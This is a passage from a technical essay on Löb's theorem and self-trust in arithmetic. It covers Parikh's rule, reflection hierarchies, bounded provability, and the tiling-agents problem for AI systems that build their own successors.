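PA proves this conditional exactly when PA + ¬X proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem this happens only if PA already proves X. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states the theorem for any consistent system that has a mechanically specifiable list of axioms, contains some basic arithmetic, and can prove "if I am consistent, then my Gödel sentence is unprovable". PA + ¬X can prove the corresponding conditional about itself, so the theorem applies here.

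If X is Goldbach's conjecture, self-trust about X means that if the conjecture is false, one can add its negation to PA without contradiction. PA could prove this only if PA + ¬X proved its own consistency. The proof of Gödel's theorem does use the sentence G, and a critic of self-reference can object to that. But a ban on G and its equivalents would also cover ¬□⊥, which states the system's own consistency, and without that sentence the system cannot state self-trust about ⊥ either.

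The ten-line derivation does not use the other possible source of the problem, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. This fits the LessWrong comment that Löb's theorem also holds in minimal logic, which keeps the usual rules for "if ... then", "and" and "or" but has no special rule for ⊥ (contradiction).

For the comment to be right, the diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions must also survive when the arithmetic itself uses the weaker logic. Visser and Zoethout state them, together with Löb's theorem, for arithmetic with intuitionistic logic. That logic drops the law that either X or not-X holds, but keeps the rule about contradictions. Only that rule separates it from minimal logic, and arithmetic can supply the rule itself. From 0 = 1 we get, for any number a,

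a = a × 1 = a × 0 = 0,

and for any other number b we likewise get b = 0, so that a = b. Every equation follows in this way, and more complex sentences follow once their parts do. If "not X" means "X implies 0 = 1", then X and not-X together give 0 = 1, and with it every sentence of arithmetic.

The comment is therefore right, and dropping the rule from the logic does not make it safe for a system to trust its own proofs, because a system of arithmetic that proves a contradiction still proves 2 + 2 = 3.

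### Following a list of rules blindly

Viliam ended with a different picture, in which he commits at the start to a particular list of rules compatible with PA. He then follows them blindly, even when clever statements force him to do things that seem wrong but are technically permitted.

This is a fair description of a formal system, since its rules are applied mechanically, without checking whether a line looks sensible. But it concedes too much, because if PA is sound, following its rules never leads to a false statement. Whether it is safe to follow a list blindly depends on what is on the list. The list must not include □X → X for any X that the system does not already prove, but it can include a rule that looks almost the same.

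The logician Rohit Parikh introduced this rule in 1971. It allows anyone who has proved □X to write down X as the next line. The rule applies only after we have proved □X, whereas we can use the sentence □X → X anywhere, including in an argument that merely supposes □X. The derivation of 2 + 2 = 3 needs the sentence, not just the rule. If we replace line 6 with the rule, we can still prove □L → □X. To get □L → X, we would suppose □L, derive □X, and then infer X. The rule does not allow the last step, because □X depends on a supposition. The derivation therefore never reaches L.

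The discussion under *intuitive cooperation* includes a story, based on the film *Inception*, that illustrates the same difference. Your dream self always does what your real self does, and a stranger gives you the idea that if you dream this very idea is true, you will sell the family company. You work out what would follow if you dreamed it was true, realize that this is what the idea states, and end up selling the company. Your reasoning relies on the general claim that whatever you do in a dream you also do awake. If you had only a rule for acting on dreams you have actually had, working out the consequences of a possible dream would not commit you to anything. The post's author advised Viliam to keep a "solid barrier" between what he imagines about himself and what he does, and Parikh's rule provides such a barrier.

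A similar restriction applies in the opposite direction. PA's first derivability condition lets us go from a proof of X to a proof of □X, but only if the proof of X uses no assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for the corresponding rule of GL. The implication X → □X is much stronger, and Visser and Zoethout show that adopting it for every X is equivalent to adopting (□X → X) → X for every X, the formula in Yudkowsky's puzzle. In classical logic this gives □⊥, so the system would prove its own inconsistency. A sound system can use both rules, from X to □X and from □X to X, as long as it does not adopt either of the corresponding implications for every X.

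Parikh's rule adds no new theorems to a sound system. It is even enough for the system to be right whenever it proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists. Visser and Zoethout prove this by removing boxes one at a time. In a derivation, their argument starts at the first use of the rule. Up to that point, the derivation is an ordinary proof of □X. Since the system is right about existence claims of this kind, a proof of X exists, and we can insert it in place of the step that used the rule. We repeat this until no uses remain. The claim □X → X, by contrast, adds theorems. If □ refers to the enlarged system's own proofs, adding the claim makes X provable. Even if □ refers only to PA's proofs, the claim for X = ⊥ lets the enlarged system prove PA's consistency, which PA alone cannot prove.

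Parikh's rule is not safe for every consistent system. PA with the extra axiom □⊥, the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system, proves its own inconsistency. If we give this system Parikh's rule for its own proofs, it can infer 0 = 1 from that false statement, and so it becomes inconsistent.

### How much the rule saves

Parikh's rule gives a sound system no new theorems, but it can make proofs much shorter. Buss reports in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that Parikh's 1971 paper describes theorems X of PA whose shortest proof is far longer than the shortest proof of □X. The gap can be as large as any primitive recursive function, meaning any function a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. These include exponentials, towers of exponentials and much faster-growing functions. Parikh also generalized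 the result to several boxes in a row.

For example, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "S has no proof in PA of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had a proof that short, PA would prove S and could also refute it by verifying that the proof exists. So if PA is consistent, S is true, and any proof of S in PA must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. PA can prove S by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it.

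PA has a much shorter proof of □S. If S is false, then S has a proof, so □S holds. If S is true, a finite check would confirm it, and PA can prove that anything a finite check confirms is provable, so □S also holds in this case. This argument does not carry out the check, so it easily fits in a book. Parikh's rule then gives S in one more line.

So a system that strictly avoids self-trust can still have most of the convenience self-trust seemed to offer, but it cannot prove that the rule providing this convenience is harmless. Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, note that PA cannot prove that provability with Parikh's rule coincides with ordinary provability. Visser and Zoethout obtain a result of this kind from a single instance, the statement "if the rule leads to a contradiction, then there was already a contradiction without it".

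Suppose PA could prove that instance. If PA proves □⊥, then the rule leads to ⊥, and PA can verify this step. So PA would prove □□⊥ → □⊥, which is self-trust about the sentence □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, its own inconsistency, which a sound system does not prove. A designer can add Parikh's rule to PA's rules and let a machine follow it blindly, but the reason to think this is safe is that PA is sound, and the designer has to get that assurance from outside PA.

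## Second view: trust only a weaker system

PA cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove that PA is sound, because Löb's theorem limits only what a system can prove about its own proofs.

The simplest example is PA with one extra axiom, ¬□⊥, where □ still means provability in PA. This axiom states that PA is consistent, so logicians call the enlarged system PA + Con(PA). Let X be 2 + 2 = 3 again. The enlarged system proves □X → X as follows.

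1. PA proves ¬X, so it also proves □¬X.
2. If □X holds too, the proofs of X and ¬X together make a proof of a contradiction. So □X → □⊥.
3. The extra axiom is ¬□⊥, so ¬□X.
4. Since □X is false, □X → X.

If PA is sound, the extra axiom is true and the enlarged system proves only truths. It therefore proves □X → X without proving 2 + 2 = 3.

PA + Con(PA) is therefore a counterexample to the overly broad version of Löb's theorem in the reply to Viliam under *intuitive cooperation*. The post's story avoids this mistake because Shady's friend T can safely vouch for him.

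For many sentences whose truth nobody knows, PA + Con(PA) also proves that they are true if PA proves them. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by a finite calculation. PA would then refute the conjecture, so if PA also proved it, PA would be inconsistent. PA + Con(PA) therefore proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then it is true" without settling the conjecture. The same argument works for every Π₁ sentence, meaning a sentence that a single checkable counterexample would refute. The argument does not work for "there are infinitely many twin primes", because no finite calculation could refute that claim. Proving the same implication for every sentence requires assuming more than PA's consistency.

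### A ladder of systems

Let PA₀ be PA. Let PA₁ be PA₀ together with the axiom □₀X → X for every sentence X, where □₀ means provability in PA₀. Let PA₂ be PA₁ together with □₁X → X for every X, and so on. All these systems are sound if PA is. Each proves, for every sentence X, that if a lower system proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, none of them can prove this about itself for every X.

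Arranging systems in a circle does not help either. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) points out that if each system in a circle proved the next one consistent, the first could combine these results to prove its own consistency.

The ladder has no top. We can collect the axioms of all the finite levels into one system, PA_ω, which proves that any given finite level is right. The next level, ω + 1, adds the assumption that PA_ω is right, and we can continue through the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

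Alan Turing studied such a climb in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), adding a statement of consistency at each step. He showed that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a system at level ω + 1 that proves it. The result depends on how we describe the infinite level, so it does not defeat Gödel's theorem. A simplified version of Turing's trick shows this dependence. For a Π₁ sentence X, describe a system D that has the axioms of all the finite levels and, if X has a counterexample, also an axiom stating that D is consistent. If X is false, D proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The next level has an axiom stating that D is consistent, so it proves X.

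If X is true, the extra clause never takes effect, and D is level ω. But to know that D belongs on the ladder, we must already know that X is true, so the method does not help us establish X.

Solomon Feferman extended the result in *Transfinite Recursive Progressions of Axiomatic Theories* (1962). The axioms he adds at each new level state that, for every number n, if the previous system proves that n has a given property, then n has it. With suitable descriptions of the levels, the resulting systems together prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But no mechanical procedure can list the suitable descriptions. If one could, a single formal system would prove exactly the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

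### Agents that build their successors

In mathematics, people usually start with a weak system and justify it with a stronger one. An agent that builds its own replacement has to work in the other direction. In 2013, the LessWrong post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper on this problem by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They modelled self-modification with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A later Alignment Forum post, *seeking collaborators*, gives a more exact definition, under which a set of properties tiles if, whenever both an agent and its successor have those properties, no self-modification will change them. The successor is often the same agent at a later time.

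Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal G, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The agent could check the successor's actions one by one if it knew them in advance, but the main reason to build a successor is that it may find actions its builder has not thought of. The builder therefore needs a general argument. It can verify from the successor's program that the successor will perform an action b only after proving that b serves G. To conclude that b really does serve G, the builder also needs

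for every action b, if the successor's system proves b → G, then b → G.

If the successor uses the builder's own system, trusting the successor means trusting that system's proofs of every sentence b → G. By Löb's theorem, the builder can prove that these proofs are trustworthy only if it already proves that every action serves the goal, including the harmful ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that it can stop an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites of itself. An agent that only wants to keep running until tomorrow has the same problem, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it has not yet found.

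The ladder avoids the obstacle by letting the builder give its successor a weaker system. For example, a floodgate might have a series of controllers, each allowed to act only on a proof that the town will stay dry.

- The first controller uses PA₃. It can prove that PA₂ is right about which actions keep the town dry, so it may build a controller that acts only on proofs in PA₂.
- The second controller uses PA₂ and can approve a successor that uses PA₁. It does so on the strength of a proof in PA₂, and the first controller's argument already covered actions of that kind, including the building of successors.
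- The third controller uses PA₁ and can approve a successor that uses PA₀.
- The fourth controller uses PA₀, which is ordinary PA. It can still open or close the gate when PA proves that this is safe. It cannot approve a fifth controller that acts on unseen proofs in PA.

A designer who expects a hundred replacements can start at level 100, but each replacement uses up a level. Starting at an infinite level only postpones the choice of a finite limit. A controller that uses PA_ω can give its successor any finite level, but that level limits how many generations can follow. Higher infinite levels also run out, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

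### Going down forever

The countdown would not matter if there were an endless sequence of systems, each able to prove that the next one is right. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a sequence, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its systems are consistent but not sound. Łełyk and Walsh describe another such sequence, due to Albert Visser.

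No cleverer construction can fix this. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories in which each theory extends PA and proves the next one sound. Every theory in such a series has only nonstandard models, so it can be true only of number systems with extra elements besides the natural numbers. Each theory therefore proves something false about the natural numbers.

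For example, suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. On day n, it waits if the system Tₙ proves that it will press the button on a later day. Otherwise, it presses the button.

1. On day 1, either the agent presses the button or T₁ proves that a press will come later.
2. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, so T₀ proves that in either case there will be a press on day 1 or later.
3. On day 0, the agent therefore leaves the button alone.
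4. By the same reasoning, T₁ proves that there will be a press on day 2 or later, and so on for every system in the sequence.

Every system proves that the agent will press the button, and each day's decision follows correctly from trust in the next day's system, but the agent never presses it.

Working with Paul Christiano, Fallenstein avoided this result by asking for less. In their sequence, each system proves only that the next one is consistent. The definition uses ZFC, the standard set theory. Tₙ is PA with the extra axiom

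if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, and PA can prove this for any particular n. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number of a proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has a false first part, so Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and continuing back to T₀ gives finitely many systems, all of which ZFC can prove consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, and hence that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove this and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later systems are then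 also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and if PA is sound, so is every system in the sequence.

Trust in consistency is enough for Π₁ goals, by the argument about counterexamples. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a finite calculation can determine whether the world has survived up to a given time. The sequence does not help with the button, because "someone will press it eventually" is not a Π₁ sentence. Each generation also proves fewer theorems than the last, but after some point the systems all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

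PA can prove each link in the chain separately if ZFC is consistent, but it cannot prove that all the links hold. Łełyk and Walsh state this limit for every such sequence that a program can list, and they credit the theorem to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. The agent can therefore approve its immediate successor but cannot prove in PA that the whole scheme works.

Łełyk and Walsh also report how much trust is possible in an infinite sequence of theories. A theory is 1-consistent if everything it proves of the form "some number passes this finite check" is true. It is 2-consistent if this also holds for statements of the form "there is a number m such that every number p passes this finite check". A program can list an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next one 1-consistent. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can do the same for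 2-consistency. This limit applies to the button, because the claim that it gets pressed has the second form: a press on day m means that no number p is a proof in Tₘ of a later press. Some sequences that no program can list do achieve this for 2-consistency, depending on how they are encoded in arithmetic, but an agent could not compute its successor's system from such a sequence.

### Counting steps instead of levels

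Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a method called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same system. One version adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Call the new system T. For every statement φ(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T thus trusts its own proofs, but each time it does so, κ drops by one. When κ is 0, these axioms are trivially true, so if PA is sound, all of T's theorems are true when κ is 0. When κ is 1, the axioms state that whatever T proves about κ is true of 0, which we have just shown. By induction, T's theorems are true for every value of κ.

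Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that its action will prevent disaster for the next κ steps. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and takes over after one step. If κ > 0, the axiom guarantees that the successor's actions will prevent disaster for κ − 1 steps. The agent can check the first step itself, for a total of κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to check. The agent can therefore approve a successor exactly like itself. Since the argument works for every κ, no disaster ever happens.

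In return, when a helper that uses T proves a lemma, the agent can conclude only that if κ > 0, the lemma is true. T can never prove κ > 0, because it would then prove its own consistency. The method also suits only goals that the agent can divide into finite stretches of time. A task such as "eventually press the button" has no deadline, so κ steps may not be enough.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives an acceptance rule that compares numbers of steps and uses only PA. An agent X accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X therefore accepts an exact copy of itself, for which the proof is trivial, and any program that PA proves will never lose. By construction, X cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, an accepted Y cannot lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two, and so on. People can make this safety argument from outside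 PA by assuming that PA is sound, but X does not have to prove it before accepting Y.

### Weaver's proposal

The mathematician Nik Weaver kept the agent's system and changed what the agent must prove before acting. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine M that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant that uses the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Even if M can verify that the assistant works correctly, it can conclude only □A, which means that A is provable in their shared system. To get A itself, M has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it has already established that a proof exists.

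A simple solution would be to let M act on □A as well as on A. This resembles Parikh's rule, applied to actions instead of theorems. Weaver accepts that this solves the problem with the assistant, but gives two cases it does not cover. M might prove "A or □A" without proving either part, although each part would permit the action. Or A might be a claim about every number, and M might prove that it can prove each instance without being able to prove the general claim.

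We cannot solve the second problem by requiring a system to prove a general claim whenever it can prove that it proves every instance. One such claim is that no number g is the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in the system. For each g, either a finite check confirms the claim for g, or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. The system can therefore prove that it proves every instance. If it also proved the general claim, it would prove its own consistency.

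M also cannot ignore every "it is provable that" in the sentences it proves. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver instead adds a predicate, "is assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification, in whatever formal system. Every sentence A implies that A is assertible. If A and "A implies B" are both assertible, so is B, and if every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the claim. A further axiom states that all these axioms, along with the axioms of arithmetic and logic, are assertible. Since that axiom is assertible too, the system can prove, step by step, that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible. It therefore proves a single sentence stating that all its theorems are assertible.

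M may now act once it has proved that A is assertible. If M proves "A or □A", either part implies that A is assertible, so M can act. If M proves that it can prove every instance of A, then every instance is assertible, and so is A.

The drawback is that M cannot infer A from "A is assertible". If it could, a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible" would lead to a contradiction. M refutes L, because L would imply both that L is assertible and that it is not. But if assertible sentences had to be true, the refutation of L would show that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L. The logic must also be intuitionistic for statements involving the new predicate, since otherwise M could prove that a contradiction is assertible.

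M therefore acts on claims without concluding that they are true. Weaver shows that if the underlying system of arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or that such a sentence is assertible. This is good evidence that the new rule for action is safe, but it depends on the underlying system being sound, which M cannot prove.

### A program that replaces its own proof checker

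Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis described in his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, puts part of this into practice. It starts with a small proof checker that accepts only very simple steps, which makes the checker easy to inspect but the proofs long. A user can then supply a checker that takes larger steps and a proof that it accepts only what the original checker could have proved. If the current checker accepts that proof, Milawa switches to the new checker. Davis built a series of increasingly powerful checkers this way.

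Löb's theorem does not prevent the switch, because Milawa only has to prove "if the new checker accepts X, then X has a proof in the original system", not that its theorems are true. After the switch, Milawa accepts X even though no one has written out the original proof, much as Parikh's rule allows the step from □X to X. The new checker does not need a weaker system, since it proves no new theorems and only proves the old ones faster. But an agent that has to prove its actions safe needs more, because a proof that its successor acts only on theorems of the agent's own system does not establish that those theorems are true.

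Davis and Magnus Myreen later used another prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa proves only true statements. Their proof covers the program down to the machine code that runs it. HOL4 uses a stronger logic than Milawa's, so this is another case of using a stronger system to verify a weaker one.

### Tiling without proofs of safety

All these repairs still require the agent to prove something before it acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent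 follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to relax one of their assumptions, so that an agent may be somewhat wrong about which future choices will be best. It argues that the error carries over to the final result without growing. Even a small error could give the agent a reason to change itself, so the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

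## Third view: trust only short proofs

So far □X has meant that a proof of X exists, however long. But an agent has limited time and memory, and acts only on proofs that fit within them. If it never handles a proof of more than a million symbols, it needs only the claim that PA's proofs up to that length are right, not that all of them are. PA can prove this weaker claim.

Let □ₙX be the sentence "X has a proof of at most n symbols". Logicians call this bounded provability. Because we are counting symbols, the alphabet has to be finite, so we write the variables as x, x′, x″ and so on, and count each dash. Numerals have to be binary, because a "0" with k copies of s in front would be far too long. The binary numeral for k takes about log k symbols, where log is base 2.

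### Checking every short proof

Fix a number n and a sentence X. PA proves □ₙX → X, whichever of two cases holds.

- X has a proof of at most n symbols. Then PA proves X, and "if □ₙX, then X" follows, since anything implies a theorem.
- X has no such proof. There are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols, and PA can confirm of each one that it is not a proof of X. So PA proves ¬□ₙX, and the conditional follows because PA refutes its first part.

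Whichever case holds, PA proves line 6 of the ten-line derivation with □ₙ in place of □, for any n we name. If X is 2 + 2 = 3 and n is a million, the second case holds, provided PA is consistent. Since PA is sound, proving line 6 in this form cannot lead to a proof of 2 + 2 = 3. The rest of the derivation fails for a reason involving lengths, which we can see only by counting the symbols in each line.

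The second case takes a lot of checking because the number of candidate proofs is exponential in n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of length 100, and every interesting proof in PA is longer than that.

### Each limit, but not all limits at once

PA can do this for any given n, but not for every n at once, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

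- For each number n, PA proves □ₙX → X.
- PA proves "for every n, □(□ₙX → X)". It can carry out the argument from the two cases itself, with n as a variable.
- PA proves "for every n, □ₙX → X".

The first two claims hold for every X, but the third holds only if PA proves X. Every proof has some length, so "X has a proof of at most n symbols, for some n" means the same as □X. The sentence in the third claim therefore expresses full self-trust about X, and Löb's theorem applies to it as before. To get from the second claim to the third, PA would need self-trust again, because it would have to drop the □ from infinitely many sentences at once.

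This gap stopped Weaver's machine. Pudlák's *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes it for sentences of the form "there is no contradiction within n symbols".

An agent can therefore choose any limit, but it must choose one. If it later gets more memory, it needs a new proof for the new limit, and no single proof in PA covers all the upgrades it might receive.

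### What the assurance costs

When X is the false sentence ⊥, self-trust up to length n amounts to ¬□ₙ⊥, "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys results on the length of the shortest proof of this sentence in PA.

In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that a system needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0, to prove that it has no contradiction of at most n symbols. His argument uses the kind of sentence that illustrated Parikh's rule, "I have no proof of at most n symbols", which has only long proofs. That sentence follows by a short argument from the absence of short contradictions, so a proof of that absence can't be very short either. Pudlák later improved the bound to the order of n/(log n)² for proof systems with a rule that lets one name an object already known to exist and keep using the name.

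Pudlák also found an upper bound: PA has proofs of ¬□ₙ⊥ whose length is polynomial in n, much shorter than exhaustive checking would suggest. PA has no formula that defines truth for all its sentences, but it does have one for sentences up to any given complexity, and a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. So PA can prove that the axioms in such a proof are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. Most of the work in proving the bound is keeping these formulas and arguments short.

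The stronger system PA + Con(PA) has a very short proof that PA has no contradiction of length n or less. Its extra axiom rules out contradictions in PA at every length, so the proof only has to substitute the numeral for n, which takes about log n symbols.

In the opposite case, where a system proves that a stronger one has no short proof of a contradiction, the system's proofs probably have to be long. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no proofs of length polynomial in n that PA + Con(PA) has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Proving the conjecture would also settle whether P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in the theory of computation, so a proof is unlikely to come soon. Freund and Pakhomov found a system stronger than PA for which PA does have polynomial-length proofs. It adds to PA a "slow" consistency statement, which PA cannot prove but which is weaker than Con(PA).

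An agent limited to proofs of n symbols might also want to prove, within that limit, that no such proof reaches a contradiction. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this the bounded consistency problem and describe it as open in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a study of programs that read each other's source code before they act. They ask whether their version of PA can prove ¬□ₙ⊥ in about n symbols.

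### A Löb sentence with a limit

The main objection to this view is that the Löb sentence can have a length limit too. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded provability, and later published it as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). He wanted to apply it to programs that cooperate after a limited search for proofs about each other. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he concludes that unlimited computing resources do not cause the odd behaviour of agents that reason this way.

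The theorem concerns a whole family of sentences. Let p[k] be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets a limit f(k) for each k. Write n for f(k). Suppose that for some number k₁ the system proves

for every k > k₁, □ₙp[k] → p[k].

If f grows fast enough, there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for every k > k₂.

Whether f grows "fast enough" depends on how many symbols the system needs to verify a proof. Let E(m) be a bound such that whenever X has a proof of at most m symbols, the system can prove □ₘX in at most E(m) symbols. The system must also be able to prove this fact about itself. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k), which Critch writes as f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)).

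The proof follows the ten lines of the original derivation and keeps track of lengths. It uses a second, smaller limit m = g(k), where g grows faster than any multiple of log k but slowly enough that E(m) stays well below n. The condition on f ensures that such a g exists. All the lines below assume that k is large.

1. L[k] ↔ (□ₘL[k] → p[k]). The diagonal lemma supplies this, with a single proof for all k.
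2. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most m symbols. By line 1, □ₘL[k] → p[k] then has a proof that is longer only by some multiple of log k.
3. On the same supposition, □ₘL[k] has a proof of at most E(m) symbols, because the system can check the proof of L[k].
4. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of p[k], with a length of roughly m + E(m) plus a multiple of log k. For large k this is less than n. So □ₘL[k] → □ₙp[k].
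5. □ₙp[k] → p[k]. This is the self-trust that the theorem supposes.
6. □ₘL[k] → p[k], from lines 4 and 5.
7. L[k], by line 1.
8. □ₘL[k]. Lines 1 to 7 are one proof of a general statement about all large k, and it has some fixed length. To get L[k] for a particular k, the system only has to put in the numeral for k, which adds a multiple of log k. For large k the total is less than m.
9. p[k], from lines 6 and 8.

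The limit could have stopped the argument only at line 4 or line 8, but it doesn't. The reasoning is the same for every k, so the proof of L[k] grows only as fast as the numeral for k, and the limits grow faster.

### How much it costs to check a proof

The theorem therefore rests on assumptions about how concisely the system can write and check proofs. Duclaux and colleagues list four: the system can express every computable function, it can write the number k using at most a constant multiple of log k symbols, it allows abbreviations, and it can check a proof of m symbols with a proof at most a constant multiple of m symbols long. The last assumption makes E linear. In his preprint, Critch gives the linear rate only as an estimate.

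Duclaux and colleagues replace it with a theorem. They fix a concrete system, PA with two extra constants for the moves in a game, and prove that E is at most a polynomial of degree 16. The proof doesn't need abbreviations. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, has verified the result. The bound takes up 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of code, most of which language models wrote. Before proving it, they had proved the bounded theorem only on the assumption that some such bound holds.

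Degree 16 is good enough for f(k) = k because the proof applies E only to proofs of length m, and m can be as small as (log k)². Checking them takes about (log k)³² symbols, and k eventually outgrows any power of log k. If we ignore constant factors, k overtakes (log k)³² at k = 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A better choice of m would lower this figure, and the constants would raise it.

The theorem guarantees that a threshold k₂ exists, but nobody has computed it. An agent with a limit of a million symbols may still be below it, so someone who favours this view can hope that real agents are too. I would not rely much on that hope, since the argument gets easier to carry out as the agent's resources grow.

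### Which limits are safe

Goldbach's conjecture shows the difference between limits. Let G[k] be the sentence "2k + 2 is the sum of two primes", and consider the claim

for every k, if G[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then G[k].

- Suppose f(k) is a million for every k. PA proves the claim. A proof is at least as long as its last line, and G[k] contains the numeral for k, so only numbers with fewer than a million binary digits can have such a proof. That leaves finitely many values of k, and the argument from two cases deals with each.
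- Suppose f(k) is half the number of binary digits of k. This limit grows forever, yet PA still proves the claim, because no proof of G[k] can be that short. The limit is safe and useless.
- Suppose f(k) = k. By the bounded theorem, PA proves the claim only if it also proves that every even number beyond some point is the sum of two primes. Nobody has managed to prove that.
- Suppose f(k) = (log k)². If checking has a linear cost, this limit is no better than f(k) = k. With a cost of degree 16, the theorem requires f to outgrow (log k)¹⁶, so it does not settle the case.

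PA can even prove that there is no contradiction within a limit that eventually covers proofs of every length. The limit comes from a function F that grows faster than any function PA can prove to have a value for every input. Freund and Pakhomov's main theorem implies that PA proves "if F(x) has a value, there is no contradiction within x symbols". Let h(k) be the largest x for which F(x) is at most k, or 0 if there is none. PA then proves, for all k at once, that there is no contradiction within h(k) symbols. As k increases, h(k) eventually passes every number. But PA cannot prove that h(k) keeps growing, so it cannot conclude that it is consistent.

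### A fixed limit as an axiom

PA proves self-trust for any fixed limit on proof length, but adding self-trust as an axiom to avoid proving it can make the system inconsistent. Suppose we add the axiom "if this system proves 2 + 2 = 3 in at most N symbols, then 2 + 2 = 3", where "this system" means PA plus the axiom itself. For large N, the enlarged system proves 2 + 2 = 3.

The derivation uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L has a proof of at most M symbols, then 2 + 2 = 3". M is small enough that the work of checking an M-symbol proof fits within N. If N is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and the work grows as the 16th power of M, M can be 10⁵⁰, since (10⁵⁰)¹⁶ is 10⁸⁰⁰. The axiom is short because N has about 3,300 binary digits. The proof of L uses the axiom and a fixed pattern of reasoning, so its length grows only with log N, while M can grow like a root of N. Once N is large enough, the proof of L fits within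 M symbols, and 2 + 2 = 3 follows.

PA avoids this because its own proof of the corresponding claim is long. If that proof were short enough for L to have a proof within M symbols, PA would prove 2 + 2 = 3 as well. Friedman's lower bound reflects the same fact, since it rules out very short proofs in PA that PA has no short contradictions. An agent can therefore trust its own proofs up to a fixed length if it produces a long proof that they are right. To get the same assurance from a short proof, it has to use a stronger system, such as PA + Con(PA) for proofs in PA.

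## Fourth view: change what counts as provable or believed

The derivation of 2 + 2 = 3 uses a Löb sentence and the three derivability conditions, in addition to self-trust. A system that adopts another notion of proof, a weaker arithmetic or a different kind of belief may not satisfy all three conditions. It can then keep some self-trust without proving that 2 + 2 = 3.

| What changes | What fails in the derivation | What the system gains |
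|---|---|---|
| A proof counts only if no disproof comes earlier | The box passing through implications, or □X → □□X, or both | A proof that no proof of 0 = 1 counts |
| A proof counts only if it uses a consistent initial part of the axioms | □X → □□X | A proof that no proof of 0 = 1 counts |
| Sums or products need not exist | At least one derivability condition | A proof that it does not prove 0 = 1 |
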